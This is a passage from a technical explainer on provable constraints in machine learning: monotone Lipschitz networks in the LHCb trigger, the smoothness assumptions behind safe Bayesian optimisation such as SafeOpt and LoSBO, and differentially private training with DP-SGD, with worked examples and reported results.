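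Quantised networks go further and typically store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which has only 256 possible values. Integer arithmetic helps with proofs because sums of integers are exact unless they overflow, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which works in this way, as a possible route to sound verification. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains and certifies quantised networks directly. The paper's own method trains networks whose loss changes little when their weights change slightly, without assuming a particular form of quantisation.

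A weaker guarantee is available for 8-bit networks in their final, compiled form. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests them with random changes to an input and certifies that their outputs are probably stable under such changes. On two real 8-bit systems, it reached a verdict for 199 of 200 inputs, while a deliberate attack succeeded on 55.3% and 65.3% of inputs. An attack can succeed with a change smaller than the certified radius, because random changes rarely point in the worst direction.

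## Monotone networks that select collisions at the LHCb experiment

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, collides bunches of protons. One of its experiments, LHCb, mainly studies b-hadrons, particles that contain a beauty quark. Its detector reads out about 30 million bunch crossings a second, but LHCb can store only about 100,000 of them. A program called the trigger selects which ones to keep in real time, and LHCb can never recover what it discards (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023, *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*).

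The trigger's first stage partly reconstructs each crossing and keeps about a million per second, which the second stage reconstructs fully. In Run 3, the data-taking period from 2022 to 2026, both stages use neural networks that are monotone in some inputs and have a bounded Lipschitz constant. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams developed the design for this purpose in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021).

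### What physicists want from the score

A b-hadron lives about 1.6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on average and travels about a centimetre before it decays. The tracks of its decay products therefore meet some distance from the proton collision. Because b-hadrons are heavy, these tracks also tend to have high transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). The trigger combines two or three tracks into a candidate, which a network scores. The most useful inputs are the tracks' transverse momentum and a displacement measure called $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$, which is large when a track does not appear to come from the collision point.

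In the simulated training data, the most extreme candidates are mostly background. Particles that hit detector material can produce tracks far from the collision, and false tracks can appear to have very high momentum. Because few b-hadrons live longer than about 10 picoseconds, an ordinary network learns to reject the most displaced candidates. This keeps the most b-hadrons overall but loses the longest-lived ones, which especially interest physicists. The network would also reject undiscovered long-lived particles, which nobody can include in the training data.

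In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) summarise the rule they want as "outliers are better". A monotone score implements this rule because a trigger that keeps one candidate also keeps any otherwise identical candidate with higher momentum or displacement.

The score should also change little when the detector drifts or its calibration is slightly off. Physicists must correct their measurements for what the trigger rejected, and this is harder if small errors in the inputs can change the score a lot.

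### Adding a slope to a bounded network

The construction starts with a network $g$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\lambda$ in the $L_1$ norm. If one input rises by $t$ and the others stay fixed, $g$ can fall by at most $\lambda t$. Let $I$ be the set of inputs in which the score must not fall, and define

$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}x_i.$$

When an input in $I$ rises by $t$, the added term rises by $\lambda t$, which is enough to cancel any fall in $g$, so the score $f$ never falls. The slope of $f$ is between 0 and $2\lambda$ in each input in $I$ and between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ in every other input, so the construction also limits how much drift can change the score.

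The $L_1$ norm limits the slope in each input separately, whereas a Euclidean bound limits the combined length of all the slopes. With a Euclidean bound, $f$ would still be monotone, but it could not be flat in several chosen inputs at once. For example, to cancel the added term in four inputs, $g$ needs a slope of $-\lambda$ in each, for a combined length of $\sqrt4\,\lambda=2\lambda$. A Euclidean bound permits only $\lambda$, so the score would have to keep rising even where the best score is constant. The $L_1$ norm also lets engineers set the sensitivity to each input individually by rescaling that input.

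To enforce the bound, Kitouni and colleagues limit the columns of each weight matrix $W$. Column $k$ contains the weights that carry input $k$ to all the neurons in the layer. In the $L_1$ norm, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. If a network has $m$ layers and no column sum exceeds $\lambda^{1/m}$, the product of the layer constants is at most $\lambda$. The program therefore replaces each weight by

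$$W'_{jk}=\frac{W_{jk}}{\max\left(1,\ \lambda^{-1/m}\sum_i|W_{ik}|\right)}.$$

With three layers and $\lambda=2$, the absolute values in each column can sum to at most $2^{1/3}\approx1.26$. In a column with entries 1.5, −0.9 and 0.6, they sum to 3, so the program multiplies the column by 0.42 and gets 0.63, −0.38 and 0.25. It leaves columns within the limit unchanged. Dividing the whole matrix by its largest column sum would also enforce the bound, but it would shrink every column even if only one exceeded the limit, and Kitouni and colleagues found that it gave slightly worse results.

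This is a reparametrisation, so the bound holds at every training step. To check compliance, an inspector can add up the columns of the rescaled weights and confirm that the code adds the linear term with the right $\lambda$.

The networks use the sorting activation GroupSort, which, unlike ReLU, does not weaken slopes. This matters especially here because $f$ is flat only where $g$ falls at the full rate $\lambda$. Nolte and colleagues had no proof that networks with column limits can approximate every function that satisfies the bound, but one exists for a variant that limits each weight in the first layer and the row sums in later layers.

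### Comparison with non-negative weights

A network with non-negative weights, like the aircraft network, can be made monotone in only some of its inputs by leaving the other inputs' first-layer weights unrestricted. Later layers mix all the inputs, so their weights must still be non-negative. Kitouni and colleagues' design allows negative weights in every layer, but the designer has to choose a maximum slope. If the best score rises more steeply than $2\lambda$ in a monotone input, the network cannot match it.

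Kitouni and colleagues' design can be accurate even in very small networks. On a dataset of criminal reoffending, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters. An earlier method, which increases a penalty until a solver can certify that the network is monotone, reached 68.8% with 23,112 parameters.

Rounding can break this proof because it depends on one term cancelling another, unlike the proof for sums with non-negative weights. Where $g$ decreases at almost the maximum allowed rate, rounding errors can make $f$ decrease slightly. An error in the last digits of a score makes little difference to a trigger, but the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and so does not cover it.

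### The networks in Run 3

The table shows the original designs. In the second stage, separate "topological" networks score candidates made of two and three tracks.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers or width | $\lambda$ | Inputs in which the score cannot fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, two tracks | 4 | 3 layers of width 20 | 2 | Momentum and displacement |
| Second stage, two tracks | 9 | 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons | 1.75 | Three momentum inputs and the smallest $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$ |
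| Second stage, three tracks | 17 | 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons | 2 | Six momentum inputs and the smallest $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$ |

In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) tried a range of values of $\lambda$ for the second stage, aiming to keep many simulated b-hadrons while preventing input errors within the detector's resolution from changing the score much. For example, the two-track network uses the logarithm of $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$, so a 10% overestimate of $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$ raises that input by about 0.095. The slope is at most $2\times1.75=3.5$, so the raw score rises by at most 0.33. If drift affects several inputs, the limits add up.

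The second-stage networks also clip each input at five standard deviations from its mean. Clipping never reverses the order of two values, so the score remains monotone, but increasing a candidate's displacement beyond the limit does not raise it.

LHCb later retrained both networks and chose new Lipschitz constants, as described in its *Topological Trigger Update 2024 April* (2024). According to *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026), the constraints on summed momentum and on the momentum of the whole candidate applied only from 2022 to 2024. The constraints on the smallest transverse momentum and the smallest $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$ have applied throughout Run 3.

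The constraints had the intended effect in simulation. Kitouni and colleagues compared networks on a simplified, two-input version of the first-stage task. The unconstrained network's efficiency, the share of wanted decays it keeps, fell as particle lifetime increased. The monotone network's efficiency was nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but a few percent lower overall. Monotone decision trees also kept the long-lived particles, but their jagged decision boundary could cause sudden changes in efficiency that are hard to correct for.

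Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network of the second stage on a type of decay that was not in its training data. The network kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. Its efficiency still fell at the largest displacements.

### Why efficiency still falls at very large displacement

The theorem compares two candidates that differ only in the chosen inputs. In real events, the inputs change together. Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ and the score

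$$f=0.5a-b.$$

The construction permits this score with $\lambda=1$ if $a$ is the only chosen input. The network is $g=-0.5a-b$, whose slopes of −0.5 and −1 are within the bound. Adding $a$ gives $f$. If $b$ stays at 2 while $a$ rises from 2 to 4, the score rises from −1 to 0, as the theorem requires. But if $b$ always equals $a$ in the data, the score is $-0.5a$, which falls from −1 to −2 over the same rise in $a$.

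In general, if $b$ depends on $a$, the slope along the data is

$$\frac{df}{da}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}\,\frac{db}{da}.$$

The constraint guarantees only that the first term is not negative. Constraining $b$ as well would solve the problem when both inputs rise together, but not when one falls as the other rises. For example, the score $a+2b$ is monotone in both inputs, but when $b=-a$ it equals $-a$, which falls as $a$ rises. Kitouni and colleagues warn against constraining both inputs in such a pair.

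The second-stage networks leave several inputs unconstrained, including the significance of the candidate's flight distance. Delaney and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to these inputs, whose values can look much more like background at large distances. They constrained only some inputs to avoid unwanted biases.

Albrecht and colleagues identify a background that makes the problem worse in Run 3. The average number of visible proton collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3, so the trigger more often combines tracks from different collisions into a single candidate. These false candidates can seem to have flown a long way, with apparent lifetimes of up to 10 picoseconds. Because the number of real b-hadrons falls exponentially with lifetime, false candidates dominate at large lifetimes, and a network can learn to give long-lived candidates lower scores.

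The b-hadron's lifetime is not an input to the network, so the theorem cannot cover it, whichever inputs are chosen to be monotone. Two or three tracks are usually only part of the decay, so the network receives only related quantities such as $\chi^2_{\mathrm{IP}}$. Albrecht and colleagues state that the score cannot be formally guaranteed to rise with lifetime.

The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the score's dependence on lifetime, except for a smooth rise that lets the network reject candidates that decay almost immediately. In simulated decays with lifetimes above 4 picoseconds, the two-track network's efficiency fell by 2.5 percentage points per picosecond without the penalty and by 1.1 with it. For the three-track network, the fall shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7, with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The penalty directly targets unwanted dependence on lifetime but, like other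 penalties, does not guarantee that the trained network will avoid it.

### Shifting the detector in simulation

LHCb also uses networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but no added slope, to identify muons and electrons in the first stage. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the bound makes these networks more robust. It compares the deployed networks with otherwise identical but effectively unconstrained ones when the simulated detector is distorted.

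The constrained and unconstrained networks performed identically without distortion, and small distortions barely affected either. The bound helped only when distortions were large. When the researchers moved two muon detector stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the constrained network kept 83% of muons and the unconstrained one 75%. When they made the energy deposits of electrons 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. The researchers held the rate of false identifications fixed in each comparison.

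LHCb does not expect the stations to move that far, so the bound has little measurable benefit under normal conditions. These percentages could not have been calculated from the theorem, because it limits the change in score per unit change in the inputs. Most of the inputs are logarithms, and a shift of a few millimetres can make a small quantity several times larger.

A smaller Lipschitz constant would have made the networks more robust to large distortions but less accurate under normal conditions, so Casais Vidal and colleagues did not reduce it. Most of the improvement over the previous method came from combining several measurements. Below a momentum of 6 GeV, the electron network kept 69% of simulated electrons, compared with 12% for a cut on the ratio of energy to momentum.

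### Results on real collisions

Efficiency is harder to measure on real collisions because the discarded decays are missing from the data. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2025) describes how LHCb estimates it. Beauty quarks are usually produced in pairs, so particles outside the decay of interest can be enough to make the trigger keep a crossing. Among those crossings, physicists count how often the decay would also have passed on its own. Both ways of passing tend to be more common at high momentum, so physicists calculate the efficiency separately in narrow momentum ranges.

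Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High-Level Trigger in Run 3*, applied this method to 2024 data and found that the first stage was significantly more efficient than the trigger in Run 2. They attribute the gain to the removal of an earlier hardware stage, so the result is not evidence that the networks improved efficiency.

Results for the second stage in 2025 were mixed. A proposed software change, LHCb's *exploring possible topo. 3-body thresholds*, compares the topological networks with selections written for specific decays. The two-track network kept more than 90% as many events as the dedicated selection for a decay that produces three tracks, but the two- and three-track networks together kept only 70% as many for a decay that produces four. A group of physicists who rely on these networks called the networks' efficiency "lower than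 desirable".

Part of the reason is limited storage. LHCb's *Interim topo. trigger tuning for 2025 data-taking* set the thresholds at 0.997 for two tracks and 0.9999 for three, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match 2024's output rates. The later proposal would add a version of the three-track selection with its threshold lowered from 0.99974 to 0.99934. In simulation, this raised efficiency for one type of decay by roughly 15%, but LHCb would have to write 5.1% more data to tape.

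None of these measurements includes an unconstrained network, so they do not show how much the constraints raise or lower efficiency on real collisions. A later comparison on stored data would be biased, because the existing trigger has discarded most of the candidates on which the two networks would disagree. LHCb records some collisions without requiring a particular trigger decision, but too few to measure these efficiencies.

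## Smoothness assumptions in safe Bayesian optimisation

The LHCb physicists could limit how steeply their networks respond because they controlled the weights. Engineers who tune a physical machine can't control how steeply its performance responds to its settings, so they can only assume a limit. If the assumption is true, a good result at one setting proves that nearby settings are safe to try.

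Suppose engineers are tuning a drone's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. They can adjust settings such as how strongly it reacts to tilt. Each test flight gives a noisy measurement of performance, and performance below some limit $h$ may mean a crash. The engineers know at least one safe setting and want to find the best one in as few flights as possible. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the flights so far and uses it to choose the next setting. Safe Bayesian optimisation adds the requirement that performance must not fall below $h$ on any test flight. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts this with constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which only the final setting has to meet the limit.

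### Gaussian processes and kernels

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any list of settings are jointly normal. For each setting $x$, it gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance that the model assumes between the values at $x$ and $x'$ before any trials. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

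$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ determines how far apart two settings can be before their values become nearly unrelated.

Take a single setting with $\ell=1$ and a model that starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. After a noise-free reading of 1 at $x=0$, the model gives

$$\mu(x)=k(0,x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{1-k(0,x)^2}.$$

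At $x=0$ the estimate is 1 with no uncertainty. At $x=1$ it is 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and far away the two values return to 0 and 1. After $t$ noisy readings $y_t$, the formulas become

$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $k_t(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each tried setting, and $\lambda$ is the model's assumed noise variance.

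The kernel also determines how smooth the modelled functions are. The squared exponential kernel assumes functions with derivatives of every order, which rules out kinks and jumps. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and a parameter controls how rough. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that comparisons of the two on controller tuning have given ambiguous results. In safe optimisation, the kernel affects both the speed of the search and which settings the program treats as safe.

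### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The most popular method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs a safe starting setting, the limit $h$, and a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the unknown performance function $f$. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It computes a confidence band $\mu(x)\pm\beta\,\sigma(x)$ and keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier bands. Call the band's lower and upper edges $l(x)$ and $u(x)$.
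2. It adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $l(x)-L\,\|x-x'\|\ge h$.
3. It lists the safe settings that might be the best, meaning those where $u(x)$ is at least as high as the highest $l$ in the safe set.
4. It lists the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. These are the ones where a true value as high as $u(x)$ would prove a new setting safe.
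5. It tries whichever setting on the two lists has the widest band.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and the program eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. The program cannot reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

They also mention a variant that treats a setting as safe if the band's lower edge is above $h$ at that setting. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt to work without a Lipschitz constant, so the modified algorithm's safety depends only on the band.

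Either version needs $f$ to stay inside the band, so the choice of the multiplier $\beta$ matters a great deal. Suppose the limit is 0 in the example with one reading of 1. The band alone then classifies every setting within 0.47 of the first as safe when $\beta=2$, but only those within 0.10 when $\beta=10$.

### The theorem behind the band

Each kernel has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The space contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, and limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its norm,

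$$\|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

SafeOpt's safety proof needs a number $B$ that is at least as large as the norm of the true performance function.

Roughly, $B$ limits how high and how steep the function can be. A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which relaxes SafeOpt's assumptions about noise but still requires a known norm, uses the inequality

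$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|_k\sqrt{2\,(k(x,x)-k(x,x'))}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel, the right-hand side is at most $B\,\|x-x'\|/\ell$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $B/\ell$. A function that rises by 2 over a tenth of a length scale therefore has a norm of at least 20.

The norm enters the proof through the space's inner product, which satisfies $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$. Without noise, the estimate $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of the readings, $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, so

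$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|=\Big|\Big\langle f,\;k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle\Big|\le\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x).$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the second function in the inner product has norm $\sigma(x)$. The multiplier $\beta=B$ is therefore enough. Noise adds a second term. If $R$ limits the spread of the noise and $\lambda$ is at most 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the function stays inside the band at every setting in every round, provided that

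$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right)+2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

This probability is only over the noise in the readings. The performance function is fixed, so the guarantee holds for every function whose norm is at most $B$.

This formula is newer than SafeOpt, for which Sui and colleagues used the multiplier $\sqrt{2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)}$, where $B$ bounds the squared norm and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about the function. In the tenth round, with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the multiplier exceeds 300. With a band 300 standard deviations wide on each side, the algorithm could rarely prove any new setting safe.

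### A rule of thumb in place of the constant

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of replaced the theorem's multiplier with a rule of thumb. Most of their examples set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4, and the quadrotor experiments used 2. A badly chosen multiplier only makes ordinary Bayesian optimisation less efficient, but in SafeOpt it can lead to an accident, so engineers cannot safely find a good value by trial and error.

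To test whether the lost guarantee matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they first fitted a Gaussian process to each of 10,000 noisy data sets and drew the band with $\beta=2$. On average, the function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 fits, though the number varied widely between functions.

They then ran versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. Three versions used the newer formula with different values of $B$ and $\delta=0.01$. The table also includes their own alternative, LoSBO. Final performance is measured on a scale where 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the function's maximum.

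| Version | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

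On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with the rule of thumb tried an unsafe setting. The average was much lower, which fits the successes engineers have reported with such rules. But someone tuning a real machine has only one function and does not know whether the rule often fails on it.

Setting $B$ too high can prevent the algorithm from starting to explore. This happened in more than two thirds of the runs when $B$ was twice the true norm. The kernel can also be wrong. In another test, where the model's length scale was four times too long, about one run in eight was unsafe.

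Engineers have no practical way to work out $B$ in advance. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

This is difficult partly because the RKHS norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of some simple functions on the interval [−1, 1]. The norm of $\sin(2\pi x)$ is 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 for three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. The function $|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1, has a norm of 1.53 for the roughest of these kernels, but its kink at zero makes the norm infinite for the other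 two.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the performance function and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it treats a setting $x'$ as safe if

$$y-E-L\,\|x-x'\|\ge h.$$

The proof takes one line. The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and moving to $x'$ can lower it by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|$, so

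$$f(x')\ \ge\ f(x)-L\,\|x-x'\|\ \ge\ y-E-L\,\|x-x'\|\ \ge\ h.$$

For example, suppose a reading is 3 above the limit, the noise is at most 0.5 and $L=2$. The true value is at least 2.5 above the limit and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within $2.5/2=1.25$ is safe. If $L$ is really 4, the safe radius is 0.625. At a distance of 1.25, which the program classified as safe, performance could be 2.5 below the limit.

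If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next, but a poor model can only make the search less efficient. Engineers can therefore adjust $\beta$ or the kernel without weakening the guarantee, even during the search. In the experiments, LoSBO with $\beta=2$ had the best final performance in the table, with no unsafe runs.

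However, Fiedler and colleagues gave LoSBO a valid $L$ in their experiments by measuring the slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The SafeOpt versions received the same $L$, so the comparison was fair, but it did not test what happens when $L$ is wrong. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding a nearly optimal setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases.

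Engineers can at least relate a Lipschitz constant to what they know about the machine. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety limits, each with its own constant, and suggests estimating the constants from simulation data or a sensitivity analysis. The guarantee then depends on the simulated machine being at least as sensitive to its settings as the real one. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also assumes a known Lipschitz constant, partly because it can be more intuitive to estimate than a norm.

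### Why measurements cannot supply the missing number

The program cannot learn $L$ or $B$ from its trials alone, because even perfect measurements at finitely many settings are compatible with arbitrarily large values of both. Suppose $g$ is a function in the kernel's space that is zero at every tried setting but not everywhere. Then $f$ and $f+cg$ produce identical readings for every number $c$, while the slope and norm of $f+cg$ grow without limit as $c$ increases.

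For example, if readings at 0 and 1 are both 3 above the limit, a constant function with $L=0$ fits them. So does a function that drops in a straight line to 3 below the limit at 0.5 and then climbs back, which has $L=12$.

A safety proof needs upper bounds on the constants, but measurements can only give lower bounds. The steepest slope between two noise-free readings is a lower bound on $L$. The smallest norm of any function that passes through the readings is a lower bound on $\|f\|_k$. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) constructs a lower confidence bound for $L$ from noisy data, and notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every input.

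Safe exploration makes the problem worse, because the program can only collect data where the machine is safe, and performance may change fastest at the edge of that region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by $a$ at each step. The state slowly shrinks towards zero when $a=0.9999$ but grows without limit when $a=1.0001$. Data from well inside the stable range would give little warning of this sudden change.

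### Estimates from data and what they assume

Any estimate of an upper bound on a function's slope needs an assumption about how the function behaves between the measured settings. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a statistical method for estimating this bound, the Lipschitz constant $L$. The method repeatedly draws batches of random pairs of points from existing data, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite maximum to these slopes. The maximum of the fitted distribution is the estimate of $L$. The method assumes that the steepest slopes follow this type of distribution and that the data cover the regions where the function is steep.

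Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm instead. In each round, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates their norms, and uses one of the highest as $B$. By the statistical theory, it can ignore roughly the 80 largest norms if a 10% chance of underestimating is acceptable. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimated the norm from data, but the 2025 paper adds a proof that the resulting search is safe.

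The key assumption is that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the generated norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a Bayesian prior, an assumption about which functions are likely. SafeOpt's original guarantee covers every function within the norm bound, while theirs holds on average over the functions the prior could produce. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. But the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions the program generates, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works on machines that behave differently.

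The method also worked on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm keeps balanced upright. It improved the controller over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe. With the paper's parameters, the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability of about 89%, so engineers would need stricter parameters where a failure could injure someone.

Wenzel and colleagues avoid a random prior by assuming that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. As the program measures such a function on finer grids, the norm of the smoothest function through the readings approaches the true norm at a predictable rate. The program fits a curve to this trend and extrapolates it to estimate an upper bound on the true norm. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the smoothest of the three kernels, the estimated bound was 65.03, and the true norm was 64.69.

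They describe the method as partly heuristic because the theory concerns infinitely fine grids. They also write that the estimate was always an upper bound in their tests, but their table contains one exception. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the roughest kernel, the estimate was 4.49873, while the true norm was 4.49880. The error is tiny, but it shows that the estimate is not a proved bound.

The method also needs noise-free readings at closely spaced settings, including settings that might be unsafe. This rules it out for tuning a real machine, but not for approximating a slow control program with a faster one, since engineers can safely run the slow program on any input.

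*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) needs neither $B$ nor $L$. It assumes that the performance function is a random draw from a model that the engineers can sample. The program generates many functions consistent with the readings and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the band. The model can include functions with sudden jumps, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, a standard formula required 21,338 sampled functions. Counting how many of them touched the edge of the band reduced the final sample to 674.

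This method also tuned a Furuta pendulum, with no unsafe trial in 20 rounds. However, the theorem covers each round separately, and with the paper's parameters it allows a 10% chance of failure per round. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 could reach 88%. Even the guarantee for a single round holds only if the engineers' model is right, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

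## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Engineers can enforce this limit because they control the training program. It matters for language models because they can memorise parts of their training text. An attacker who supplies the start of a passage can sometimes get the model to produce the rest, including a person's address or phone number.

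The constraint lies in the training rule, so the network can have any architecture.

### The definition

Let $M$ be a training program that uses random numbers, so that two runs on the same data give different models. Call two datasets neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. The program is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

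$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small extra amount $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=2$, the factor is about 7.4. The value of $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a program that published one record chosen at random would satisfy the definition with $\delta$ at that level.

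The definition limits every possible attack. Suppose an attacker tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and the test gives a false alarm for 1% of models trained without the record. If $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta$ is negligible, the test can detect the record in at most 7.4% of models trained with it. This limit holds even if the attacker has all the model's weights and knows every other record.

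### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced. In each training step, the program does the following:

1. It puts each training example into the batch with probability $q$, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If the gradient's Euclidean length exceeds a limit $C$, the clipping norm, the program shrinks the gradient to length $C$.
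3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

An accountant, which is a separate calculation, works out the total privacy loss over all the steps.

Take a network with two weights, a clipping norm of 1 and $\sigma=5$. The batch contains three examples with gradients $(3,4)$, $(0.6,0)$ and $(0,-0.5)$. The first has length 5, so the program shrinks it to $(0.6,0.8)$. The sum is then $(1.2,0.3)$. Without the first example it would be $(0.6,-0.5)$, which is exactly 1 away, and no example can ever move the sum further than that. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the example shifts the noisy sum by only a fifth of a standard deviation. For $\delta=10^{-5}$, the classical formula gives

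$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma}=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln 125{,}000}}{5}\approx0.97.$$

The formula is valid only for $\varepsilon$ below 1.

Noise of this size overwhelms the signal from a batch of three examples. With a batch of 500,000, dividing by the batch size reduces the standard deviation of the same noise to 0.00001. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

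### Why the guarantee holds for any data and any network

The privacy proof holds for any architecture, data and current weights, because clipping ensures that one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, and the noise is proportional to $C$. The program computes the new weights from the noisy sum without using the data again, and a calculation that uses only a private result cannot make it less private. The next step's gradients depend on the new weights, but the clipping limit holds for any weights, so the same argument applies.

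Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because an example outside the batch has no effect on the step. If each example has a 1% chance of entering the batch, the privacy loss for the step above falls from 0.97 to $\ln(1+0.01(e^{0.97}-1))\approx0.016$, and $\delta$ falls to $10^{-7}$.

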